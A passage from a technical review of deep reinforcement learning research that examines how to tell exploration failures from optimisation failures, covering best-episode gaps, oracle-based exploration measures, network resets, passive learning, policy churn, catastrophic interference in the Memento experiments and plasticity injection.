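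Second, an RND agent has a reason not to repeat its best episode, because familiar states earn no bonus. This was clearest when Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone. In one setting, four out of five runs reached a best return of 6,700 on Montezuma's Revenge, but returns were not consistently high because the agents had no incentive to repeat what had produced them. Under Berseth's rule, this gap would count as an optimisation failure, even though the agents were never trained to score. Even when the game's reward was included, agents that had collected all the reward they could reliably get often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. In another setting, the average return was 7,570, while one run scored 17,500 in the only episode in which it completed the first level. That score is 2.3 times the average, but an agent can learn very little from a single success.

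The experiments with larger networks are somewhat better evidence for Berseth's view. On the Atari game BattleZone, the gap between the policy and its best episodes was larger when DQN used an 18-layer residual network instead of the usual three convolutional layers. The lifetime and recent top 5% of episodes had similar returns, so the replay buffer still contained good episodes that the policy failed to match. On HalfCheetah, Berseth compared PPO networks of six depths, from 4 to 256 layers, and the gap tended to grow with depth. A shallow network had learned this task with almost no gap. Using a deeper network probably doesn't make the task require more exploration, whereas very deep networks are known to be harder to train. However, the networks also collected different data, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of optimisation.

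A more direct test would be to feed the good episodes back to the learner and see whether its average return rises. *Match or Replay* (2026) describes a version of PPO that stores successful episodes and mixes them into later training batches, treating them as if the current policy had produced them. If an agent improves when trained this way, its ordinary updates were making too little use of experience it already had. In a game with a lot of randomness, this training could also teach the agent to copy lucky gambles.

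### Why the lifetime gap widens after any decline

The best episode return seen so far in a run can never fall, so when the average return drops by 40 points, the gap between them grows by at least 40 points. This happens whether the cause is a bad update, a trapped network or poor exploration. Even raising the noise late in training would widen the gap. The top 5% of lifetime experience behaves almost the same way because it changes slowly.

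To see the difference from the recent version, suppose the policy with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 drops to a mean of 60 after 10,000 episodes, while its standard deviation stays the same. The replay buffer holds the latest 1,000 episodes.

| Time | Average return | Gap to lifetime top 5% | Gap to recent top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 41 | 41 |
| Immediately after | 60 | 81 | 81 |
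| 1,000 episodes later | 60 | 80 | 41 |
| 10,000 episodes later | 60 | 75 | 41 |

The lifetime gap nearly doubles and stays high for the rest of the run. Under Berseth's rule, we would blame optimisation throughout, although the example doesn't specify why the policy got worse. The recent gap jumps when performance falls, then returns to its old value once the buffer has replaced its contents, because the agent no longer produces episodes as good as before.

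The result is different if the policy fails only some of the time. Suppose it scores zero in 40% of episodes and performs as before in the others. The average is again 60, but the recent top 5% still average about 137, so the gap stays near 77 even after new episodes have replaced the old ones in the buffer. The learner still receives good episodes, so a complete absence of them cannot explain the decline. The lifetime gap would be about the same in both cases.

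The recent version can also help show when a decline began, if the window is short. If the best new episodes get worse before the average does, the agent may have stopped finding good behaviour. If the average falls first while the best new episodes remain good, the policy has become less consistent. A buffer that holds a million frames makes this order harder to see, because it keeps old successes long after the agent has stopped producing them.

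Even then, high-return episodes may be poor training data. In the pendulum runs of de Bruin and colleagues, the top 5% of recent episodes would look excellent at the start of the decline. The growing gap between these episodes and the policy would suggest an optimisation problem, although the cause was a lack of variety in the data.

A small gap can also mislead. A policy stuck in a parameter trap may take nearly the same actions in every episode, so its best and average returns are close together. Following the rule would then mean exploring more, even though the agent's weights may be preventing it from using new experience. Low policy entropy from any cause also narrows the gap.

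### Giving the data to an optimal exploiter

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, replace the best episode with a stricter standard. They give everything the agent has discovered to an oracle, a program that works out the best possible plan from that information. Let $R^*$ be the highest return the environment allows, $R^{\sigma}$ the oracle's return and R the agent's own. The shortfall then splits exactly into two parts:

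$$R^* - R = \underbrace{(R^* - R^{\sigma})}_{\text{exploration gap}} + \underbrace{(R^{\sigma} - R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}.$$

In their example, the maximum is 15. An agent that earns 9, and has found nothing better, has an exploration gap of 6 and no exploitation gap. In the next episode it tries a new path and earns only 3, but it discovers enough for the oracle to earn 12. Its total shortfall has doubled to 12, while the exploration gap has fallen to 3. The other 9 points are an exploitation gap that comes from exploring, so an exploitation gap is not always a fault.

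The oracle can also combine discoveries from different episodes, which Berseth's measure cannot do. Grams and colleagues tested language models in mazes and grids of rooms where an agent could collect up to three balls worth 1 to 10 points each. If the agent found one valuable ball in one episode and another in the next, the oracle could plan a route to both, so the best single episode would understate what the agent had learned about the environment. In the grids, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, earned 13.1 points and its contemporary o1-mini earned 11.8. But the oracle could earn 19.4 points from o1-mini's discoveries and only 15.0 from Claude's. An agent that moved at random earned 3.1 points, although the oracle could earn 14.2 from its discoveries.

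This precision depends on conditions that few deep reinforcement learning tasks meet. The environment has to be deterministic, and the experimenter has to know it well enough to compute both the best possible return and the best plan from partial information. In the rooms, that meant solving a route-planning problem, but in many environments the calculation is intractable. Grams and colleagues tried replacing the oracle with a language model, Llama 3.3, and found its results unreliable. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a less exact measure and gives what different exploring models found to the same fixed agent, Qwen3-4B. Differences in the agent's success then reflect what the explorers found, but only as far as this agent can use it.

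When a policy is getting worse, the oracle has the same weakness as the lifetime gap. An oracle computed from the agent's whole history in a fixed environment never loses information, so the exploration gap cannot grow and every fall in return is attributed to poor exploitation. The experimenter would have to restrict the oracle to recent episodes to find out whether the agent's data have become poorer. On a task like the physical cart-pole, where nobody can compute the optimal plan from the recorded data, the experimenter can instead train a new network on the same data.

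## Exchanging data between networks: a fresh learner and a passive copy

When an agent stops improving, a new network may still be able to learn from the data the agent collected. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

They first created an extreme case, which they call heavy priming. The task was quadruped-run, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run. SAC normally makes one update per environment step, but here the agent collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before returning to normal training. After almost a million new transitions, it still had not recovered. Penalising large weights did not help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

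Nobody trains agents this way in practice, so the experiment shows only that early overfitting can do lasting damage. It also leaves the cause of the damage unclear, because a primed agent behaves badly and so collects poor data.

To test whether poor data or poor learning was to blame, Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the same task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings. Over ten runs, the new agent's return rose quickly and approached the best possible return. They concluded that the first agent had collected adequate data but failed to learn from it.

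### What else differed between the two agents

The new agent learned from both the old data and its own experience, which it added to the buffer as it acted in the environment. If it inherited a million steps, its own would make up about 9% of the buffer after it had taken 100,000 and 20% after 250,000. Even a small share could matter, because the agent learns from these steps what happens when it follows its own estimates.

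The new agent also began with a full buffer. The first agent had made about 9,000 updates by the time it had collected 1,000 steps of data, whereas the new agent would have spread the same number of updates over more than a million steps. The new agent may have succeeded because it never trained intensely on very little data. That explanation fits the primacy bias, but it is little evidence of whether the old data were sufficient.

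The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. At the moment of the exchange, the two agents had the same buffer, algorithm and update rate, and either could have collected more data. They differed only in their weights and optimiser state, so if the first agent would have kept failing, something in one or both was holding it back.

An offline-only control would show whether the old data were enough to learn from. The experimenter would freeze the failed agent's buffer, train a fresh network on it, and continue training the old network on it for the same number of updates. Evaluation episodes for both networks would stay out of the buffer. If only the fresh network learned to run, the old data were adequate and the old network's state was the problem.

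Nikishin and colleagues do not report such a run. Lange and colleagues did something similar on the cart-pole, where a fresh network learned a good controller from a complete, frozen dataset, although they also lowered the learning rate.

### Periodic resets

Nikishin and colleagues turned the exchange into a training method. At regular intervals they reset some or all of the network's layers to new random weights, kept the replay buffer and continued training. They tested this on three algorithms: SAC, DrQ (which learns robot control from camera images) and SPR (a relative of DQN designed to learn Atari games from little experience). They reset all of SAC's layers, the last three of seven in DrQ and the last of five in SPR.

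The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores, with 95% confidence intervals. On Atari, a random policy scores 0 and a human scores 1. The robot tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, 10 robot tasks | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
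| DrQ, 19 robot tasks | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

Each score comes from the best settings found for that method. The intervals for SAC overlap, so its average gain is less certain than the other two. The effect is much clearer when SAC's results are separated by replay ratio.

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 (389–609) | 401 (308–497) |
| 9 | 459 (341–576) | 628 (514–730) |
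| 32 | 301 (193–430) | 651 (542–750) |
| 128 | 149 (86–242) | 584 (487–679) |
| 256 | 39 (18–79) | 520 (418–619) |

At one update per step, resets seem to hurt performance overall, though the intervals overlap. Without resets, SAC gets steadily worse as updates per step increase, but with them it still works reasonably well at 256. Resets therefore mainly help agents that train very heavily on the data they have.

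Resetting worked only if the agent kept its replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, return dropped after a reset but could recover within a few thousand steps. PPO has no replay buffer, so it could not recover in this way.

They also reset the weights and the optimiser state separately. On four tasks, resetting only the running averages in DrQ's Adam optimiser changed nothing, while resetting only the weights worked almost as well as resetting both. This counts against stale averages as the cause, as does the fact that Adam's averages adapt within about 1,000 updates at its usual settings. Resetting the layers to their original starting values also worked, so the first agent's problem was not simply an unlucky initialisation.

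In one task with sparse rewards, a DrQ agent made no progress even though about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal. With resets, DrQ learned a nearly optimal policy. The agent had already found the goal, so a complete failure to explore cannot explain why it was stuck. But an agent with resets also collects better data as it improves, so this result doesn't replace the offline-only control.

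Resets also don't show that early data caused the problem. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias could be a case of loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn from any new data. New weights would fix both problems. Repeating heavy priming with 100,000 updates on a large, varied dataset would be one way to tell them apart. If the agent still failed to recover, the number of updates would be a more likely cause than the narrowness of the early data.

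### Two networks, one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney studied a learner that, unlike the new agent in the buffer exchange, could not act on what it learned. They trained pairs of networks with Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with the current network and taking its value from an older copy. The two networks in each pair started with different random weights and received identical batches in the same order. Only the active network chose the actions that produced the data. The passive one acted only in evaluation episodes, which it did not learn from.

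The passive network generally performed much worse than the active one, except in easy games such as Pong. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 Atari games. They gave similar values to the actions the active network usually took, but less similar values to other actions. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew as training continued.

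To test whether bootstrapping caused the passive network's lower return, Ostrovski and colleagues trained both networks on the active network's targets. This eliminated the overestimation but narrowed the gap in return only slightly. More updates made the passive network worse, so it was not simply undertrained.

Their explanation is that the data rarely show what happens after actions the active network doesn't rank highest. Suppose in some state moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 4, and the active network ranks left highest. With four possible actions and a random action on 1% of steps, it moves right about once in 400 visits. If the passive network wrongly values moving right at 11, the data contain very little to correct it. A table of values could still correct this error with enough samples, but a neural network's estimate for moving right also changes whenever it learns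 about other actions and states.

If the active network made the same mistake, it would move right, get a poor result and lower its estimate. This self-correction happens because an agent that acts on its errors collects data that expose them. The active network's data therefore help correct its own mistakes, but the passive network makes different ones.

Two further results support this explanation. When the active network took more random actions, the passive one came closer to matching it. Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive network act and mixed its own experience into its training batches. The gap narrowed substantially when this experience made up 10–20% of the batches, and closed when it made up half. In the buffer exchange, the fresh agent's own experience could have reached a similar share early in training, so it may have contributed a good deal to the agent's success.

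### Starting from a copy of a good policy

In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally and then copied it. They froze the original, which continued to play and generate data, and trained only the copy. Although the copy started with a good policy and learned from data which that same policy had produced, its return fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

They also froze the replay buffer instead of the policy. The passive copy then got worse more slowly, probably because the buffer held data from many slightly different policies. A lack of self-correction may therefore also explain why two of the three offline cart-pole runs deteriorated.

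This kind of collapse can happen without bootstrapping. In one test, the copy learned to predict the returns that had actually followed each action, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its prediction error on the data fell, but the policy derived from its values still collapsed. The predictions were accurate for common actions but not for rare ones, and a few overestimates are enough to change which action looks best.

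A fresh network trained in the same way never scored above a random policy. This limits what the offline-only control could show. If a fresh network learned well from the failed SAC agent's buffer, the data must have been adequate. But if it failed, the data might be poor, or they might be enough for an agent that can act and so correct its own errors, but not for a passive network.

### Ensembles that share experience

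A similar problem arises when several agents explore together. In an ensemble, each member has its own network and acts in some of the episodes, but all learn from a shared replay buffer, which is meant to provide more varied data. But in an ensemble of ten, each member produces only about a tenth of the data it learns from.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compared members of such ensembles with single agents that had the same network size and total amount of data. Individual members did worse in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. Combining the members' actions by voting or averaging often made up for the loss, so reporting only the combined score can hide the problem.

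To check the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a shared buffer, with one agent playing 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, although both received the same batches. The gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. This is good evidence that learning mostly from other agents' data was enough to make the ensemble members perform worse.

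Ensemble members still did better than the agent that played 10% of the episodes, even though their data came from more policies. Lin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of states and actions helped the ensemble members. A larger buffer narrowed the gap in two robot tasks, but it did not solve the problem in a third, and it did not solve it consistently in four Atari games.

These results make the fresh SAC agent's success more surprising, because almost all its early training data came from another agent. It may have succeeded because the inherited buffer covered a whole training run, including the varied behaviour of an agent that never settled on a good policy. The difference between tasks could also matter, since the strongest evidence against passive learning comes from DQN on Atari.

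### Policy churn

To correct itself, an agent must try actions it has come to overrate, and this happens far more often than most researchers expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical DQN run on Atari, the action with the highest estimated value changed in about 10% of states after a single gradient update. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates this would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over 10 million updates, a 10% rate amounts to about a million changes per state.

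Much of this change does not improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, when return had levelled off, an update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Many of these changes are harmless because several actions lead to the same result. High churn does not therefore mean that a policy is getting worse. In the game Freeway, two runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much lower churn than the run that succeeded.

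Churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues trained a copy of a good agent on data from its frozen original, and also when they replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply only when they froze all but the last layer of the network. Shifts in the data and targets are therefore not the main cause of churn. Schaul and colleagues attribute it to noisy updates in a deep network, where learning from one batch can alter the values of actions in every state. An acting agent tests many of these changes in the environment and can correct them, but a passive copy can't, which may explain why the copies collapsed.

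Churn also helps agents explore. In many Atari games, DQN learned well even when random actions stopped after the first 2% of training, because its preferred actions changed so often. Schaul and colleagues made the agent act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates. This sometimes reduced performance even with random actions, and without them performance collapsed in most games. A change meant to improve optimisation can therefore cause an exploration problem if it makes the policy steadier.

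### Reducing churn

To reduce churn without holding back the whole policy, Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, added a penalty to the training loss. Each update uses the normal training batch and a second, reference batch of other stored experience. For a value network, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta_t) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B_{\text{ref}}}\left(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a)-Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\right)^2,$$

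where $\theta_t$ are the current weights, $\theta_{t-1}$ the previous ones and λ the strength of the penalty. The first term fits the training batch, and the second discourages changes to the values in the reference batch. For PPO, the penalty applies to changes in the policy's action probabilities instead.

The method helped on fixed tasks. On a simulated walking ant, PPO with networks four times the usual width reached a return of 3,014 after 10 million steps without the penalty and 4,917 with it (standard errors 224 and 109 over six runs). Less churn can therefore lead to a better final policy, but Tang and Berseth applied the penalty from the start, so the result doesn't show whether adding it later could help an agent already in decline.

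Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, extended the method to agents that face a sequence of tasks. They start from the fact that a small update on input x changes the network's output f at another input x̄ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\bar x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)},$$

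where η is the learning rate. If the gradients at the two inputs are at right angles, learning about x leaves x̄ almost unchanged. The more closely they align, the more each update disturbs other predictions. Tang and colleagues argue that training gradually aligns these gradients, which increases churn and makes later learning less stable. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes resets and churn reduction as two ways to counter this process, one by renewing the weights and the other by keeping the gradients distinct.

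In the experiments, PPO trained on several variants of each task in turn. The table compares ordinary PPO, PPO with completely new weights for every variant, and PPO with the churn penalty. Each score is the average return over all of training, from six runs.

| Environment | Ordinary PPO | New weights for each variant | Churn penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 61.8 | 299.9 | 160.4 |
| Mountain car | −346.6 | −322.6 | −245.7 |
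| Starpilot | 8.0 | 13.1 | 19.7 |
| Sum over 16 ProcGen games, including Starpilot | 55.0 | 70.8 | 101.8 |

On the cart-pole, new weights worked much better than reducing churn. On the mountain car, the penalised agent learned slowly at first but kept improving. Tang and colleagues suggest the penalty may have slowed the spread of newly learned exploratory behaviour, which fits the finding that churn helps agents explore.

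In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the penalised agent usually beat even the one with new weights. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that PPO loses plasticity within a single level and that the penalty prevents this loss. But each sequence consisted of five levels of the same game, so the penalised agent could also reuse what it had learned on earlier levels, while the agent with new weights started again on each one. Training both kinds of agent on one fixed level from the same starting weights would remove that advantage.

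## Restarting a stuck agent from the point where it stopped improving

An agent could stall in a game with several distinct stages if its updates change the values of actions in many states at once, because learning about a new stage would damage its play in the stages that lead there. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues tested this idea in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020). Their Memento experiment used a separate network for the part of the game beyond the point where the agent stalled.

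### The Memento experiment

The first agent was Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. It replays stored steps with large prediction errors more often, builds its targets from several steps of reward, and learns the distribution of returns instead of only their average. Fedus and colleagues added an exploration bonus for Montezuma's Revenge. The agent quickly reached 6,600 points, then stopped improving despite training for 200 million frames.

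They then trained a second agent with the same algorithm. Each of its episodes began at the position where the first agent had stalled, and it learned only from what happened after that. It soon passed the plateau, whether it started with a copy of the first agent's weights or with random ones. Its highest score was 14,500.

The first agent's replay buffer already held experience from beyond the plateau, so the agent had found a way past it. Similarly, the best episodes in Berseth's runs of this game scored far above the policy's average. Fedus and colleagues argue that the first agent could not learn from the experience in its buffer without damaging the policy that had brought it to the plateau. The second agent did not have this problem because it had a separate set of weights, so neither agent's learning could overwrite the other's. They concluded that interference, not exploration, had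 caused the plateau.

The network with the copied weights improved, which is also evidence against trapped parameters. If the old network had become unable to learn, its copy should have stalled too.

### How interference produces a plateau

Interference makes learning less efficient but does not necessarily stop it. In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues argue that a plateau occurs only when parts of the task compete for shared weights and the agent's performance on each part determines how much it learns about that part. They had suggested that Montezuma's Revenge might suffer from this problem.

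Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the policy chooses correctly in each. The policy has one weight for each situation and a shared weight that favours the same action in both. Write g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Each is largest when the policy is undecided in that situation. If the agent learns from its own choices, J₁ changes at the rate

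$$\dot J_1 = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2),$$

and J₂ follows the same equation with the two swapped. The subtracted g₂ is the interference.

Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5. Then J₁ changes at a rate of about −0.006 and J₂ at about +0.10, so the agent gets worse in the first situation while it improves in the second, where it was already better. The interference fades once the agent has mastered the second situation, but by then it rarely chooses correctly in the first, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from and its performance plateaus. With eight situations, Schaul and colleagues saw several plateaus in a row, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the last.

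Giving each situation its own weights removes the interference, but choosing actions uniformly at random during training also removes the plateau, even with shared weights. Both probabilities then rise from the same starting point. The second Memento agent had both separate weights and different training data, so in principle either change could have ended the stall.

### Results across Atari

To repeat the experiment on the full set of Atari games, Fedus and colleagues needed an automatic way to choose the starting point. They took an episode from the trained agent's replay buffer, found the earliest moment at which it reached its highest score, and started the second agent there. The second agent improved on the first in 75.0% of games with Rainbow, run without the exploration bonus, and in 73.8% with plain DQN.

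| Change | Median gain over the ordinary agent |
|---|---|
| Rainbow: second agent, one starting state | 25.0% |
| Rainbow: second agent, several starting states | 11.9% |
| Rainbow: twice the training | 3.3% |
| Rainbow: twice the network capacity | 7.4% |
| DQN: second agent, one starting state | 17.0% |

Neither longer training nor a larger network explains the gain. The second Rainbow agent needed only 5 million frames to match what the ordinary agent gained from an extra 200 million. The main text gives a 7.4% gain from doubling the network's capacity. A caption in the appendix gives no median gain, which disagrees with that figure but would be stronger evidence against network size as the explanation. In Montezuma's Revenge, training longer or enlarging the network did not reliably take the agent past its plateau.

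When the second agent failed, it was usually because it started from a bad state, such as one it couldn't escape. Using several starting states increased the share of games that improved, but the agent had to handle more varied situations and the median gain was smaller. Starting with weights copied from the first agent worked slightly better than starting with random ones for Rainbow and slightly worse for DQN, so what the first agent had learned was of limited use later in the game.

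Choosing a starting state for its high score can also exaggerate the second agent's improvement. Suppose the first agent scores 6,000 in half its episodes and 2,000 in the rest, for an average of 4,000. If the points already earned count, a second agent that starts at 6,000 beats this average by 50% without learning anything. Running the first agent's frozen policy from the same state would measure this advantage. The advantage matters less in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first agent never got past the plateau and the second more than doubled its score.

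### Measuring damage from one segment to another

Fedus and colleagues also looked for interference directly. They divided each game's states into segments, one for each score. Rainbow computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only occasionally, so between refreshes the targets stay fixed and training is ordinary supervised learning. In that period, they trained the network on one segment and recorded how its prediction error changed on the others. A rise in error on another segment means that the learning interfered there, while a fall means that it generalised.

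In Pong, training on almost any segment reduced the error everywhere. Q*bert was similar, except that predictions for the opening segment got worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the error in all the others. Breakout also showed interference, and training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. The second agent made little progress in Pong and Q*bert but improved in the other two games, as the interference account predicts. But Fedus and colleagues picked these four games because of those results, so they illustrate the pattern without showing how common it is.

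Ordinary training mixes segments, which should limit the damage, but in Montezuma's Revenge the mixture kept changing. Early on, the agent replayed almost only the first segment, then all of them together, then mostly the last. Once it had discovered all five, its replay shifted back and forth among them. Rainbow encourages this by replaying steps with large errors more often, but the mixture can also drift under uniform sampling, because an agent that spends a long time at the frontier fills its buffer with frontier states.

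A larger prediction error does not always mean a worse policy. If every action's estimate in a state rises by the same amount, the error can grow while the agent's choice stays the same. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) similarly notes that interference depends on the performance measure chosen. However, in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that their measure of interference correlated with unstable control performance across a variety of network architectures.

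Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that error on other tasks also combines forgetting with useful transfer. They propose measuring forgetting by training a copy of the learner on its own predictions. These contain no new information, so any average change in the copy's predictions must be forgetting. When they applied this to DQN on a cart-pole, forgetting rose and fell with the prediction error. In their regression tests, networks with a moderate amount of forgetting learned fastest.

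Two other studies seem to conflict with the Atari measurements. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) found in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* that bootstrapped targets tend to produce networks with little interference. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found that value networks update almost like a lookup table, while policy-gradient networks such as PPO's change their behaviour in many states at once. The results may differ because these studies looked at individual updates, whereas Fedus and colleagues followed training on a whole segment, over which small effects can add up.

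### Starting at the frontier also changes exploration

The second Memento agent starts where the first stopped improving, so it spends all its time beyond that point. If the first agent spent 2% of its steps there, the second gets 50 times as much experience of that region per frame. The first agent's buffer shows that it had seen the region, but not that it had seen it often enough to learn from it. Doubling the training time is a weak control because it would only double a small amount of experience.

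Other researchers use restarts to improve exploration. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (2020), keeps an archive of states it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues let a PPO agent collect 10% of its experience by restarting from states it had already visited. The agent, which used a single policy throughout, improved on all four simulated control tasks, with the largest gains where exploration was hardest.

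Tavakoli and colleagues also explain that restarts affect optimisation, because a network that shares weights across states fits the states the agent visits most at the expense of the rest. Starting more episodes in a region therefore changes which states the network fits well, even if the agent discovers nothing new.

A single agent can also learn successive parts of Montezuma's Revenge if its training episodes start at the right points. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes an agent that begins one jump away from the first key. Once the agent succeeds consistently, the training program moves the start back along a recorded demonstration, first to the ladder and then to the skull that comes before the ladder. Each new episode still passes through the parts the agent has already learned, so the agent keeps practising them.

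The best answer to this objection comes from *MEMENTO*, an earlier workshop version of the Memento work. In it, an agent with a separate value function for each score segment, all trained end to end, learned better on Montezuma's Revenge than the ordinary agent. The researchers then trained a single network of the original size to reproduce what the separate ones had learned. The original network was therefore large enough to represent the better solution, and the problem was how it learned.

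The table sets these results side by side, although they come from different algorithms and tasks.

| | Ordinary starts | Restarts in later states |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Rainbow with a bonus stalls at 6,600 | PPO improves in the restart experiments of Tavakoli and colleagues |
| Separate weights | Segmented agent improves in *MEMENTO* | Second Memento agent reaches 14,500 |

The main experiment compares the top-left case with the bottom-right case, so it changes two things at once. A further test is needed, in which a single Rainbow network starts half its episodes at the beginning of Montezuma's Revenge and half at the stall. If the network scored more than 6,600 from the beginning, more visits to the stall would have been enough to get past it. If it learned the new rooms but forgot how to reach them, interference would be the better explanation. There is strong evidence of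 interference in this game, but not that it was the only cause of the plateau.

### Evidence from other agents

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, measured interference in Montezuma's Revenge by the agent's success rate instead of its prediction error. They first trained a PPO agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then on the whole game from the first room. While the agent was learning the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover only after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, and never returned to its original level. Penalising the agent for departing from its old policy on stored states from the later rooms kept the success rate stable and improved the final return. This shows that learning one part of the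 game can damage a skill in another. However, this agent had no fresh data from Room 7 while it learned the early rooms, whereas Rainbow's buffer contained data from both sides of its plateau.

It is also possible to reduce interference without changing where episodes start. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, replaced only the network's activation function, with

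$$\frac{h}{1+|x/a|^d}.$$

For large d, this function stays close to h when x is between −a and a, and close to zero elsewhere. Its slope is near zero except around −a and a, so an update for one input tends to have little effect on the outputs for dissimilar inputs. Value-based agents with this function forgot less and learned more efficiently on tasks that included Atari games, even when they had large replay buffers. The change may have helped in other ways, but it did not give the agents a head start.

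Loss of plasticity is another possible explanation for poor progress in Montezuma's Revenge. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents with an exploration bonus scored higher when regular adjustments kept their weights closer to their initial distribution. The Rainbow agent with copied weights could still learn beyond the plateau, so loss of plasticity is unlikely to be the main reason the original agent stalled, though it may matter for PPO.

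Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026) make the most direct challenge to the reasoning behind Memento in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* They trained PPO on tasks whose rules or goals change on a known schedule. In one, the agent positions airborne communication platforms as the areas of high demand move. A shared network did worse as the number of phases grew, while separate networks did not, and making the shared network wider or deeper did not close the gap. This resembles the Atari result, but the gradients from different phases did not conflict. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.675 with two phases to 0.195 with twenty, close to the $1/\sqrt{M}$ expected from M gradients at right angles. They call this gradient dilution. Methods that remove conflicts between gradients did not close the gap either, so separate weights can help even without destructive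 interference.

The gridworld experiments also show that starting states matter. In one layout, a poor choice in the first phase left the agent trapped in the second, and separate networks for each phase did badly because each was trained without regard to the next phase. When every phase started from the same state, with a route to the goal, separate networks did better than the shared one.

However, gradients at right angles do not rule out interference. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that a language model's gradients for mathematics and question answering had a cosine similarity near zero throughout training, but its mathematics performance still fell later. An average over the whole network can hide conflicts in a small part of it.

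*POPE* (2026) tests a similar idea on language models, though none of these studies repeats the Memento experiment. As reinforcement learning made a model better at easy problems, the model got worse at hard ones, which the paper attributes to ray interference. The researchers then trained it on each hard problem both with and without the opening of a correct solution. The model improved on the hard problems even without the opening. Changing where its attempts began was therefore enough to ease the stall, without a second set of weights.

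## Adding fresh weights without changing behaviour

A copy of the stalled Rainbow network could learn again once its episodes began at the plateau, but the new starting point also changed its data. Testing the weights alone requires giving a stalled agent fresh weights without changing its behaviour. After a reset, the agent suddenly acts like a beginner and revisits states it had stopped visiting. If it later does better than before, either the new weights or the unusual data could be the reason. In 2023, Nikishin and colleagues proposed plasticity injection to add fresh weights without this change in behaviour.

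### How the output stays the same

The method divides the network into an encoder φ, which turns the input into features, and a head h, which turns the features into action values. In their five-layer network, the encoder was the first three layers and the head the last two. At the moment of injection, the experimenter freezes the head's weights θ and creates a new head with random weights, in two identical copies. One copy, θ′₁, goes on to learn, and the other, θ′₂, never changes. The agent's values are now

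$$Q(x) = h_{\theta}(\phi(x)) + h_{\theta'_1}(\phi(x)) - h_{\theta'_2}(\phi(x)).$$

Suppose the old head values moving left at 5.0 and moving right at 4.0, and the random head happens to give 0.1 and 0.4.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Old head (frozen) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| New head (learning) | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Copy of the new head (frozen) | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Output | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A reset would have left only the values 0.1 and 0.4, so the agent would have switched to moving right for no good reason. After injection, it still moves left. If later updates raise the new head's value for moving right from 0.4 to 1.6, the output becomes 4.0 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 5.2, and the agent switches because of what it has learned.

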